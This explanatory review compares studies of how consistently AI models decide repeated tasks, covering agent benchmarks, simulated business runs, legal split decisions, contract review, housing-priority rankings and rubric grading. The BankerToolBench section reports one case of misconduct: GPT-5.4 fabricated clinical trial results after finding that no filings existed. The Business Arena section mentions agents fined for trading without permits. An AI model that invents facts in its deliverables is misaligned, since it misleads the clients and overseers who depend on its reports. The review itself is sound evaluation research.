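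Bennett and colleagues found that results varied partly because agents did not always look for the missing details. On some tasks, a model would search the project's messages and work out the right convention on one run, then not search on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages on 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched them on only about 15%. Searching was associated with a 29.7% gain in Kimi K3's task-level pass@1, the largest gain of any model. Agents also differed in how well they used what they found, and some still lost marks for hedging.

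A firm could probably reduce this kind of inconsistency by having software fetch the relevant messages before the agent starts work. Another reminder about where to look might not help much, because the agents already had those instructions.

The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 was wider on the revised version than on the original, even though scores were higher. One possible explanation is the p(1 − p) argument, since agents that once failed most tasks now succeed on more than half. The gap may also be wider because the new tasks reward a search that some agents make only occasionally.

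### Which scores can be compared

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads the table in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with a pass@1 score of 84.2% (±4.3 points) on the 240-task version. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, each agent now runs every task three times, and the leaderboard gives the average.

| Model | Measure | Score | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | pass@1 | 24.0% | original, 480 tasks |
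| Gemini 3 Flash | pass^8 | 13.4% | original, 480 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | pass^4 | 56.3% | version 1.1, 240 tasks |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | pass@1 | 84.2% | version 1.1, 240 tasks |

The leaderboard does not list the share of tasks that Carbon solved on all three runs, but the average score limits the possible range. Carbon failed 15.8% of its runs. If every failure was on a different task, it solved about 53% of the tasks all three times. If it failed the same tasks every time, it solved about 84%.

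The rise from 13.4% to 56.3% does not measure how much consistency improved, because the test also changed. Four successes in a row are easier than eight. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task has a 66% chance of solving it four times in a row and a 43% chance of solving it eight times in a row. The shorter series cannot explain the whole rise, because Gemini 3 Flash's pass^4 could not have been higher than its pass@1 of 24.0%. But the revised tasks are also clearer, which Bennett and colleagues say raised scores overall, and nobody has separated that effect from the improvement in the models.

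Other published scores are easy to confuse with these. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* still describes 480 tasks, and its scores by profession imply an overall score of at most 62.5% for Fable 5.1, below the 68.6% from version 1.1. The *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate implementation by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Qwen4 Max first with 59.1%.

Mercor's business is another reason for caution. The company licenses to AI developers more than 50,000 tasks written by the same network of experts that built the benchmark. It forbids training on the tasks in version 1.1, but a developer could buy similar ones. A model trained on those similar tasks might improve more on the benchmark than on a law firm's own files.

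### Complete pieces of banking work

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, on 80 banking tasks and tested them on 20 others. Before this training, the small model earned 1% of the marks and the large one 3%. Afterwards, the small model earned 11% or 13% and the large one 12% or 14%, depending on the training method. Training on similar tasks therefore raised average marks far more than an eightfold increase in size did, but the experiment did not measure consistency.

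An investment banking benchmark has 100 tasks, each requiring work that a junior banker would hand to a senior one, such as a working Excel financial model with matching slides. Bankers needed five hours for the average task and up to 21 for the longest. The rubrics average about 150 weighted criteria, and an output passes if it earns at least 80% of the marks. The researchers chose this threshold because it best predicted which outputs bankers would rate as needing only light edits or none. The bankers did not rate any output as ready to send.

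The best of nine models, GPT-5.4, passed 16% of the tasks on a single run and 13% on all three of its runs. The ratio of these rates, 0.81, is higher than any in the original APEX-Agents results, but those cover eight runs rather than three. If each extra run eliminated 8% of the tasks an agent had passed every time so far, its ratio would be 0.85 over three runs and 0.56 over eight. The higher ratio therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was more consistent than Gemini 3 Flash.

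GPT-5.4 was consistent mostly because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. If it passed 13 tasks on every run, a pass@1 of 16% means its results could have varied on only about five to nine others. It must then have failed the remaining 80 or so every time.

Lau and colleagues describe the scores as stable because each model's average changed by only 1 to 2 percentage points between runs of the whole benchmark. But a client receives a single piece of work, and scores on individual tasks could have varied much more than the average. If the score on each task varied independently with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 points, the average over 100 tasks would have a standard deviation of only 1 to 2 points.

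The study's examples of failure suggest that GPT-5.4 handled similar obstacles differently. In one task, it requested five company filings and received an error message for four of them, with a recommendation to check which filings were available. It repeated the failed requests instead and finished the task with one document. In another task, it followed the same recommendation, found that no filings were available, and made up clinical trial results for a drug. Because these were different tasks, the examples do not measure consistency directly, but they resemble the uneven searching that Bennett and colleagues saw across runs of the same task.

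The bankers often disagreed about quality. When one banker gave an output one of the better ratings, a second agreed well under half of the time. Even if an agent produced identical work every time, different managers could judge it differently.

### Running a simulated export business

In *Business Arena* (2026), Pan, Lian and colleagues from Alibaba's Accio group measured results in dollars. An agent starts with $80,000 and runs an online export shop for 30 simulated days. It buys stock, sets prices, answers customers and applies for the permits each market requires. The team ran 15 models ten times each in the same simulated market.

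Only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 ended every run with at least their starting capital. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, $188,488, but lost money in one of its ten runs. Across all models, 51% of runs lost money. About 35% of the variation in final net worth was between runs of the same model, so a single trial would be a poor basis for choosing a model.

The four models that never lost money were also the only ones whose fines for trading without a permit averaged $100 or less. But fines alone do not explain the other models' losses, since Gemini 3.1 Pro lost money even though its fines averaged only $2,900.

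The 15 models include five pairs in which one is a newer version of the other.

| Older and newer model | Average final net worth | Standard deviation | Runs that kept the starting capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | $117,000, $169,000 | $19,000, $47,000 | 10, 10 |
| Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 | $53,000, $112,000 | $28,000, $43,000 | 1, 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,000, $94,000 | $32,000, $37,000 | 6, 4 |
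| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen 3.8 Max | $48,000, $89,000 | $31,000, $51,000 | 0, 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5, MiniMax M3 | $21,000, $43,000 | $28,000, $35,000 | 0, 1 |

In every pair, the newer model earned more on average, though only barely for Claude Opus. The newer models' results also varied more in dollars, probably because a successful shop reinvests its earnings, so a small early difference between two runs grows. Relative to the average, the variation fell for Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax and rose for GPT and Claude Opus. The newer model kept its starting capital more often in three pairs and less often in one. The standard deviations are rough estimates because each model had only ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran in a special "pro" reasoning mode.

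Which model is most dependable also depends on how much the owner can afford to lose. GPT-5.5 finished with about $71,000 less than Gemini 3.1 Pro on average, but its standard deviation was less than a third as large and it never lost money. Both finished well below the $436,195 earned by the best hand-designed strategy, a fixed-rule program that used only information available to the agents.

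## Legal questions on which judges disagreed

In the US federal Courts of Appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, three judges usually hear a case together. When they split two to one, both sides publish their reasons, so there is a record of competent lawyers disagreeing on a legal question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 of these split decisions to test whether a model favoured the same party every time it was asked, and found that models of that time often did not.

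### Twenty runs of 500 split decisions

The researchers had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case to about 665 words, with three paragraphs of facts and one of legal argument for each side. They told it to argue both sides with equal strength and not to hint at who had won. They also had it change the names, because models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training.

One question comes from a 1994 Colorado case about a new state law that closed certain records of traffic and alcohol charges to anyone who planned to use them for direct advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a treatment programme refused to sign a promise not to advertise and challenged the law. The state argued that the constitution gives nobody a right to government records for commercial use, and that people who have only been accused deserve privacy. The challengers replied that criminal proceedings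 have long been open to the public and that the constitution also protects advertising. GPT-4o gave its more common answer in 12 of 20 runs, Claude 3.5 in 11 and Gemini 1.5 in 10.

Every run used the same wording and a temperature of zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define stability as the share of runs that give the more common answer, so it equals 1 minus the flip rate. They call a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 runs favours the other party.

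| Model | Unstable questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| o1 | 14 of 50 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |

The o1 figure is less certain (±12 percentage points). It also includes sampling randomness, because OpenAI fixed that model's temperature at 1.

Under this strict definition, a model with a 5% chance of favouring the other party on each run has a 64% chance of counting as unstable over 20 runs, but less than a 10% chance over two. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a stability just below 100%. The 43% for GPT-4o therefore doesn't mean that it changed its answer in 43% of runs.

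Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also counted how often each model agreed with the real court. GPT-4o did so in 53.9% of runs, Claude 3.5 in 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 in 46.4%. They give a margin of about 1 point and conclude that the first two did slightly better than chance. But they calculated this margin as if all 10,000 answers were independent, when they are 20 repeats of 500 questions. A margin based on the 500 questions is roughly 4 points, and none of the three models then clearly differs from chance. Claude 3.5 was by far the most consistent model, yet it agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o.

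A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The opposite conclusions came from weighing the arguments differently. In the Colorado case, the outcome depended on whether the restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question differed from run to run.

### Newer models on close cases

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, came closest to repeating this test on newer models. They used only 15 split decisions, five each from the American set, England and Wales, and Ireland. They mainly studied how far arguments sway a model, but they also ran the cases with only the facts and the legal question and measured how often each model gave its most common answer.

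A separate test, with AI-written arguments for both parties, measured how often the winner changed when the order of the parties and their arguments was reversed. The table compares larger and smaller models from the same developers, all at their higher reasoning setting.

| Larger and smaller model | Most common answer, no arguments | Winner changed when order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97%, 89% | 18%, 22% |
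| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 nano | 93%, 86% | 17%, 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92%, 85% | 11%, 27% |
| Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 8B | 94%, 86% | 26%, 31% |

The larger model was steadier in every pair on both measures, including at the lower reasoning settings. The Qwen3 pair is the best evidence about size, because the two models belong to one family and one has four times as many parameters as the other. With more reasoning, answers were steadier in six of the ten pairs that Suttle and Lillis tested and less steady in the other four.

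All the figures in the middle column are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 runs per model, or only six or seven per case. With so few runs, a model that chose between two answers at random would still give its most common answer about 66% of the time. The figure for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was 72%, so its decisions were not far from random.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments matters well beyond ordinary inconsistency. This is clear for some models but not for others. If a model departs from its most common answer in 8% of runs, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, two runs of the same case will disagree between 8% and 15% of the time. The 11% for reversed order falls within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer in only 3% of runs, so two runs should disagree at most 6% of the time, and its 18% points to a real effect of order. (This comparison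 assumes that adding arguments does not in itself make the answers less steady.)

GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, may be even more consistent. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), it supported the court over the dissent 95.15% of the time, averaged over three runs. Since fewer than 5% of its answers favoured the dissent, its flip rate was at most 5%. But GPT-4o sided with the court only 54% of the time when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had changed the names. This large gap suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised some published decisions.

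*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) found no variation in GPT-5's answers, though it tested only one dispute. It repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. In the dispute, a woman suffers $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident, and the court must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Kansas caps compensation for this kind of harm at $250,000, and Nebraska does not.

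In half the versions, the case is in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it is in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 gave the answer they considered correct in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions, even at a temperature of 1. Gemini 3 Pro also gave it every time, compared with 52% of the time for the human judges.

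### Whether a close case should get a fixed answer

When judges split two to one on a case, it isn't obvious that a good model should pick the same winner on every run. Suttle and Lillis point out that either answer is often legally defensible. On one view, a model's divided answers fairly reflect its uncertainty about the case. The opposing view is that parties in similar cases are owed the same result, whichever side it favours.

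The two views require different measures. Suppose two of three judges favoured the first party, and three models each answer the question 20 times.

| Runs favouring the first party | Distance from the judges' 67% | Flip rate | Chance that two identical cases end differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 33 points | 0 | 0% |
| 14 of 20 | 3 points | 0.30 | 42% |
| 10 of 20 | 17 points | 0.50 | 50% |

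Comparing a model's answers with the judges' votes shows how fairly it reports uncertainty, and by this measure the model that divided 14 to 6 is better. For equal treatment, the relevant measure is the flip rate or the chance of different outcomes, and the model that never varied is better. Accuracy doesn't help with this choice, because the only available answer key is the majority's opinion.

*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2024) collected votes from the European Court of Human Rights, where seven judges decide many cases, and checked whether models were less confident when the judges had divided. The models' confidence matched the judges' disagreement only to a limited extent. The models tested are now old, but the method would work on current ones, and seven votes give a better picture of disagreement than three.

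The American results also count against treating instability as a reliable sign that a case is close. If a model's answers varied because a case was close, different models should vary on the same cases. All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability had been unrelated. The correlations between the models' stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. Every question was fairly close, which leaves less room for a strong correlation, but most of the instability still seems to be specific to each model.

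Even if a model's answers split across runs and the split accurately reflected the judges' disagreement, most users would not see it. A person who asks once receives a single reasoned opinion in favour of one party, with no sign that the next run might favour the other. Users can see the split only by running the question repeatedly or asking the model for a probability.

The argument for equal treatment draws on how courts behave. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's Supreme Court permanently removed from office after he settled a hard child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Courts in a system based on precedent can also prevent disagreement among judges from continuing into later cases, because a two-to-one decision helps settle the law for people in the same position afterwards. A model that starts afresh on every run has no such mechanism.

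One objection is that human courts do not meet this standard either. The judges in Klerman and Spamann's experiment read the same legal materials and divided almost evenly between following the law and departing from it. Litigants with the same case already get different results from different judges. This weakens the claim that an inconsistent model is worse than the courts, but it does not make inconsistency acceptable, especially for an organisation that sends all its cases to one model and could correct the problem more easily than a court.

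A more serious worry is that a model may consistently give the wrong answer. In one version of the South Dakota case, only 18% of the judges chose the law of the state where both parties lived, while GPT-5 chose it in all 25 runs. Only a handful of judges saw each version, so the percentage is rough. Posner and Saran doubt that the judges who chose differently were wrong. They read the South Dakota standard as allowing more than one outcome, and suspect that many judges were reluctant to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. They also suggest that departures from the formal law may help it develop and keep public support. If so, using a model that always gives the formal answer would remove these benefits along with the inconsistency.

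An office could partly reconcile these concerns by running a case several times before deciding it, sending it to a person if the answers differ, and applying that person's decision to later cases like it. The office would then take the uncertainty into account without leaving the outcome to chance. But repeated runs would miss many close cases. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, although judges had disagreed on all 500.

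Equal treatment also requires more than identical answers to identical files. In Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, four models wrote the parties' arguments, and a larger group of models, including three of those four, decided the cases. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on which model was judging. Two people with the same facts could therefore get different results because one had a stronger advocate. A good lawyer also affects results in human courts, but Suttle and Lillis had no comparable figures for human judges.

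### Bar exam questions over thirty days

Some legal questions do have an agreed answer. *The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam and on general reasoning problems. Each model answered every question twice in each of six trials over 30 days, which gave 12 responses per question. The test-retest consistency score is the share of identical responses.

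In one bar exam question, police ask a murder suspect's aunt where they could find firearms, and she fetches a pistol from a bedroom. The suspect wants the court to throw out the charge. GPT-4 first answered, correctly, that he would fail because a private citizen had obtained the pistol. Asked again, it wrongly answered that he would succeed because his aunt had acted as an agent of the police. In the Colorado case, neither of the opposite answers was clearly wrong.

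GPT-4's score was 1.00 on some legal questions but 0.50 on problems about the reliability of medical tests. In one of these problems, the right answer is that a person who tests positive has about a 3% chance of having the disease. GPT-4's answers were 25% and then 26%, while LLaMA's were 85% and then 5%. A score that requires identical responses counts both pairs as inconsistent, even though GPT-4's two wrong answers were almost the same.

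The study's evidence on model size is hard to use. It estimates sizes from 7 billion parameters for Mistral to more than a trillion for GPT-4. Alsagheer and colleagues report that Claude, GPT-4 and LLaMA were the most consistent, ahead of "smaller models like GPT-3.5 and Mistral". But they list GPT-3.5 at about 175 billion parameters, more than either Claude or LLaMA. They also call GPT-4 more consistent than the other models in one place and more variable than Claude in another.

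They conclude that training methods matter more than size. This is plausible, and Graham and colleagues' experiments with retrained versions of GPT-4.1 support the idea that training can greatly change consistency. However, the six models differ in both training and size, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. The trials also ran on a 30-day schedule, and a company may update its model between trials. Such variation also matters to an office that uses a rented model for months.

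### Steady errors in reading contracts

Contract review is a better test of whether consistent answers are correct. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten systems a contract and a statement, such as that the recipient may copy confidential information, and asked whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The correct answers came from existing annotations.

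The researchers chose one statement for each of 30 contracts and asked about it 12 times, using four versions of the request three times each. The versions differed in whether other statements were visible and how many labels the system had to return. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label all 12 times for 25 of the 30 statements. That label was correct for 21 statements and wrong for four.

When one form of the request was then repeated 12 times unchanged, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label every time for all 30 statements, but five of the labels were wrong. A firm that tested the model by resubmitting its contracts would have seen perfect consistency and missed the errors.

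GPT-6 Astra is an even clearer example. It gave the same label across all four forms of request on 28 of the 30 statements, which tied for the most of any system. Six of those labels were wrong, and its accuracy of 76% was the lowest of the ten systems. That ranking is partly due to the small sample, since Astra scored 82% on the full set of 2,091 judgements, close to the best score of 83%.

Zhang and colleagues tested four systems on another 93 contracts, again using the four forms of request. One of the systems, Jev, is cheaper and chooses from fixed options.

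| System | Accuracy | Same label all 12 times | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75% | 84 of 93 | 67 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 77 of 93 | 66 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80% | 72 of 93 | 64 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 76 of 93 | 70 | 6 |

Jev was the most consistent system but the least accurate. When it gave the same label 12 times, the label was right 80% of the time, compared with 92% for Claude Sonnet 5. As in the tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, agreement was a better sign of a correct answer for some systems than for others, so an office would have to check a sample of agreed answers before relying on agreement.

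Taking the majority of three answers also did little to correct mistakes, changing accuracy on these contracts by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points. Labels that were wrong on all 12 runs, which no vote can correct, accounted for 74% of Jev's failures and 42% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Voting can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one when the model is usually wrong.

Some of the steady errors may be disagreements with the annotators. Thirteen of Jev's 17 such errors concerned statements that the annotators marked as not mentioned, and lawyers can differ over whether a clause implies something it doesn't state. Zhang and colleagues did not have anyone review the labels again.

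The study provides little evidence that larger models answer more consistently. On the first 30 contracts, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 gave the same label every time on 19 statements, and the 9-billion-parameter version did so on 20. For each model, two of those consistent labels were wrong. The two versions are closer in size than the Qwen3 models that Suttle and Lillis compared, and a test of 30 statements could easily miss a modest difference.

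Choosing one of three labels also leaves less room for variation than much legal reading does. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in a set of court judgments twice, both times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. One run found 78 issues and the other 83, but only 63 appeared in both. For seven of those 63, the two runs cited no legal source in common.

Better agreement between runs would not by itself make such tools safe for courts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested models on the ordinary meaning of words in legal disputes, argues that judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time, even if rewording the question never changed its answer. In every run of Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4.1 chose the law of the state where both parties lived. By the experiment's answer key, this was always right in South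 Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. A check of consistency alone would therefore have rated GPT-4.1 as highly as GPT-5.

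## Housing priority, immigration rules and grading

A housing agency with more applicants than homes has to rank them. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave this task to two small language models, using the records of homeless households in St. Louis. Two runs of the same model often produced rankings with little in common. The following year, they retested one of the models with a different prompt, and its rankings barely changed between runs.

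### Two rankings of the same households

The records come from questionnaires that homeless services in St. Louis used between 2021 and 2024. The questions cover health, contact with the police and housing history, such as where a person usually sleeps. Each answer can add points to a total, called the VI-SPDAT score, which agencies use to help decide who gets housing first. The records are for 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people.

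Language models are unreliable at ordering hundreds of cases at once, so the researchers showed them two households at a time. The model had to choose one for transitional housing, a scarce long-term programme, and the other for emergency shelter. Each run covered about 40% of the possible pairs, picked at random. An algorithm then combined the choices into one ranking, giving a household more credit for being chosen over a highly ranked one.

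Because the records were confidential, the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers: Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They ranked each group twice with each model and compared the two rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Households | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
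| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

To see what drove each ranking, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted a household's place from its answers. For Llama's first ranking of single adults, the most influential answer was living in a shelter or outdoors. For its second, it was moving between friends' couches and shelters. Living in a car had a small effect in both rankings, but in opposite directions. In Llama's second ranking of young people, the five strongest predictors were all unanswered questions, none of which had been in the top five for the first ranking. DeepSeek's two rankings of single adults, which were the most alike, shared the same most influential answer.

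These lists are only a rough guide. Some of the listed answers, such as staying at a boyfriend's house, probably apply to very few people, and a regression can give a rare answer a large weight by chance.

The models' rankings also correlated only weakly with the agencies' own scores. Llama's correlation with the VI-SPDAT score was between −0.20 and −0.07, so it tended slightly to rank households with higher scores lower. DeepSeek's was between 0.04 and 0.22. For a second local score, which measures medical frailty, the two models' correlations were between −0.03 and 0.16.

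Critics have long accused the VI-SPDAT of bias and of oversimplifying people's needs, so the agencies' scores can't be treated as correct answers. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also checked which rankings best predicted who received intensive help. They measured the chance that a household that received this help ranked above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama 0.62 in both runs, and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Caseworkers use their own judgement, and what they can offer depends on which homes are free that week.

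The researchers tested larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, only on a simpler task. Eight models chose between households in ten pairs, ten times per pair, using short public tables of income, family size and similar facts. The inconsistency was mostly between pairs. A model might favour the needier household in one pair and the one with better prospects in the next, but it tended to repeat its choice when given the same pair again. This could mean that larger models are more consistent, but a short table is also much easier to judge than a questionnaire with dozens of answers, and the researchers did not give this task to the two small models.

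### The same model with a clearer question

The later study, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), used the same households and Llama 3 8B again, along with a Qwen model and a newer DeepSeek model of similar size. The original prompt had mentioned need and limited resources without defining who should come first. In the new prompt, the researchers asked which household was more vulnerable, and defined this as more likely to need homeless services again within two years of receiving help. They also had the models rank 500 emergency-room patients, with a prompt that explained the five urgency levels American triage nurses use.

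This time they compared runs by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Llama scored 0.90 for single adults, 0.88 for families and 0.92 for young people. A score of 0.90 means that the two rankings agree on 95% of pairs. Kendall's tau is usually lower than the Spearman correlation for the same two rankings, so the improvement on the earlier study is probably larger than the difference in scores.

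The model, the households and the share of pairs compared were the same as before, so neither model size nor the random choice of pairs can explain the change. This is strong evidence that an office can make a small model much more consistent by changing how it asks the question.

It is weaker evidence about the definition of vulnerability in particular, because the researchers changed several things at once. They allowed the model to call a tie, set the temperature to 0.1, and asked for a short reason, which they found made the choices more consistent. They also revised the prompts repeatedly to make the answers more consistent.

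### When three choices form a circle

Ranking households by comparing them in pairs can also fail in a way that a repeated run would not reveal. Suppose household A is a mother and two children staying with relatives, B is a man with heart disease who sleeps in his car, and C is a teenager who has fled an abusive home. A model might put A before B because of the children, B before C because of the illness, and C before A because of the abuse. Each choice is defensible, but no ranking can satisfy all three. The algorithm still has to put someone first, so A's place depends on how it resolves the cycle.

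Three pairwise choices between three households can come out in eight ways, and two of these are circles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A model that chose at random would produce a circle in 25% of sets of three households. In the 2026 study, the rate was between about 2% and 5%. The table converts the study's consistency coefficient into this rate for three of the four groups.

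| Cases | Circles: Llama | Circles: DeepSeek | Circles: Qwen | Tau: Llama | Tau: DeepSeek | Tau: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Families | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Emergency patients | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Qwen produced the most circles in all three groups, yet its rankings were at least as steady as those of the other models. A model that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A produces a circle on every run, but its flip rate is zero. A model could also rank the options differently on each run without producing any circles.

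An office can make the final ranking steadier by comparing more pairs, but this does not make circles less common. Pokharel and colleagues suggest first comparing all 435 pairs among 30 cases. If circles are common in this small test, more comparisons will not help, and the office needs a better question or a different model.

The study can't show whether stronger models produce fewer circular rankings, because all three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers cite earlier work in which weaker models produced more of them, but those models were judging texts, not people's need for housing. They also cite evidence that circular rankings are more common among items of similar quality. That is a concern for housing because at least half of the households in each group fell in the middle band of the VI-SPDAT.

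### Emotional stories and a fixed threshold

Many official decisions leave much less room for judgement. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether an emotional story could lead a model to depart from an explicit rule. In one case, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version of the file adds a vivid account of the applicant's fear of losing their home, and another adds an irrelevant passage of similar length, such as one about a botanical garden.

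The researchers wrote nine such cases about loans, grade appeals and medical triage. They gave the cases to eight models, from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran each version 20 times. Across all models, the approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional story than with the neutral passage. The uncertainty range was −1.7 to +1.4 points, inside the 3-point margin the researchers treat as negligible.

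The prompts told the models to ignore hardship stories, which makes the result less surprising. When the researchers removed that instruction but kept the rules against such stories, the shift was 1.0 point. In a separate test, they removed the rules and put the story among the facts of the case, and the shift was 2.4 points. They consider both shifts negligible, but the uncertainty range in the second test extends to 5.8 points, so the effect could be large enough to matter to a lender.

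Five immigration cases, added later, covered matters such as the deadline for claiming asylum and how long an applicant for citizenship must have lived in the country. In these cases, the emotional stories raised the rate of favourable decisions by 0.8 points overall. Llama 3 8B shifted by 6.1 points, twice the margin and more than any other model. The eight models contributed similar numbers of answers, so Llama accounts for nearly all of the overall shift. In the asylum case, stories of torture and persecution made no difference to any model's decisions.

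Chun and Elkins left out immigration rules with broad exceptions, because a story of hardship might legally qualify an applicant for an exception. This keeps the test fair, but it also means the cases come from the most mechanical part of immigration law.

These results measure resistance to irrelevant detail, which Rabanser and colleagues would call robustness. They don't measure whether a model repeats its decision on an identical file. The study's nearest figure for that comes from matched pairs of runs, one with the emotional story and one with the neutral passage. The two decisions differed in 2.9% of pairs. The researchers attribute these differences to random sampling, since they went in both directions about equally. But at temperature zero, where sampling should have almost no effect, the rate was 6.3% in a somewhat different group of models. So some decisions probably depended on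 which passage the file contained, even though the effects cancelled out on average.

The models were less dependable when a rule required interpretation. The researchers changed the decisive fact in each case to check whether the decision changed with it. The models passed this check 97% to 100% of the time on four loan and triage cases, but only 44% and 55% on two grade appeals that depended on judging documents.

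A further test used borderline cases. A loan applicant with a credit score of exactly 680 was approved in every run, with or without a story, because the score alone decided the case. A student who had finished 40% of an assignment needed to show "substantial progress", which the rule did not define. In the student's case, the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points overall, by 50 points for Llama 3 8B and by 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that the overall shift could be chance, since each model had only 20 runs per version.

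### Marking the same work again

Grading combines both kinds of decision, because a rubric gives explicit criteria but someone still has to judge whether the work meets them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared AI graders with human graders in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, and repeated some of the grading to see how much it varied.

GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, marked 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 of them (87%). Each item is one criterion applied to one piece of work, such as the grammar of a learner's essay or whether a chatbot's reply is interesting. The 87% figure is approximate because the items cover only 14 pieces of work. OpenAI fixes this model's temperature at 1.

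The specialised decision model Jev, which Zhang and colleagues also tested on contracts, varied less. It returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Rao and Callison-Burch had it judge five times, for each of 819 items, whether a chemistry answer met a criterion. The verdict changed at least once on about 3% of items, and on all of these Jev's average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold for a pass.

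A school could have a teacher check every verdict with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Luna gave a verdict and an explanation but no probability, so the school would have to run it more than once to find which marks change.

This would not catch every mistake, because Jev repeated most of its errors consistently, as it did on the contracts. It disagreed with the teaching assistants' marks on 19% of the chemistry items, but only 3% of its verdicts ever changed. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, gave identical verdicts when the researchers repeated part of the marking minutes later. Borderline work is still a problem even when verdicts repeat perfectly, because a student whose answer scores 0.49 fails while one with 0.51 passes.

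The gap between Luna's 13% and Jev's 3% also doesn't show which system is more consistent. Most of Luna's items had three to five possible grades, compared with two for Jev's, and judging whether a reply is interesting is a looser task than checking whether an answer includes a point of chemistry. The researchers did not run both systems repeatedly on the same items in these two tests.

### Whether the rule matters more than the model

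The best evidence for the importance of the rule comes from Llama 3 8B, because both the housing and the threshold studies changed its task while its size stayed the same. Its housing rankings went from nearly unrelated to nearly identical after the researchers changed the prompt. On the nine threshold cases, emotional stories did not shift its approval rate, but it was very sensitive to them when it had to interpret "substantial progress".

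Model size may still affect consistency. Llama 3 8B was the outlier on the immigration cases, and it agreed with Llama 3.3 70B only 71% of the time on the original nine. But the slightly smaller Mistral 7B agreed with the 70B model 97% of the time, so a small model can apply a fixed threshold well. Suttle and Lillis found the larger model more consistent in every pair they compared on split court decisions, where no rule settles the answer.

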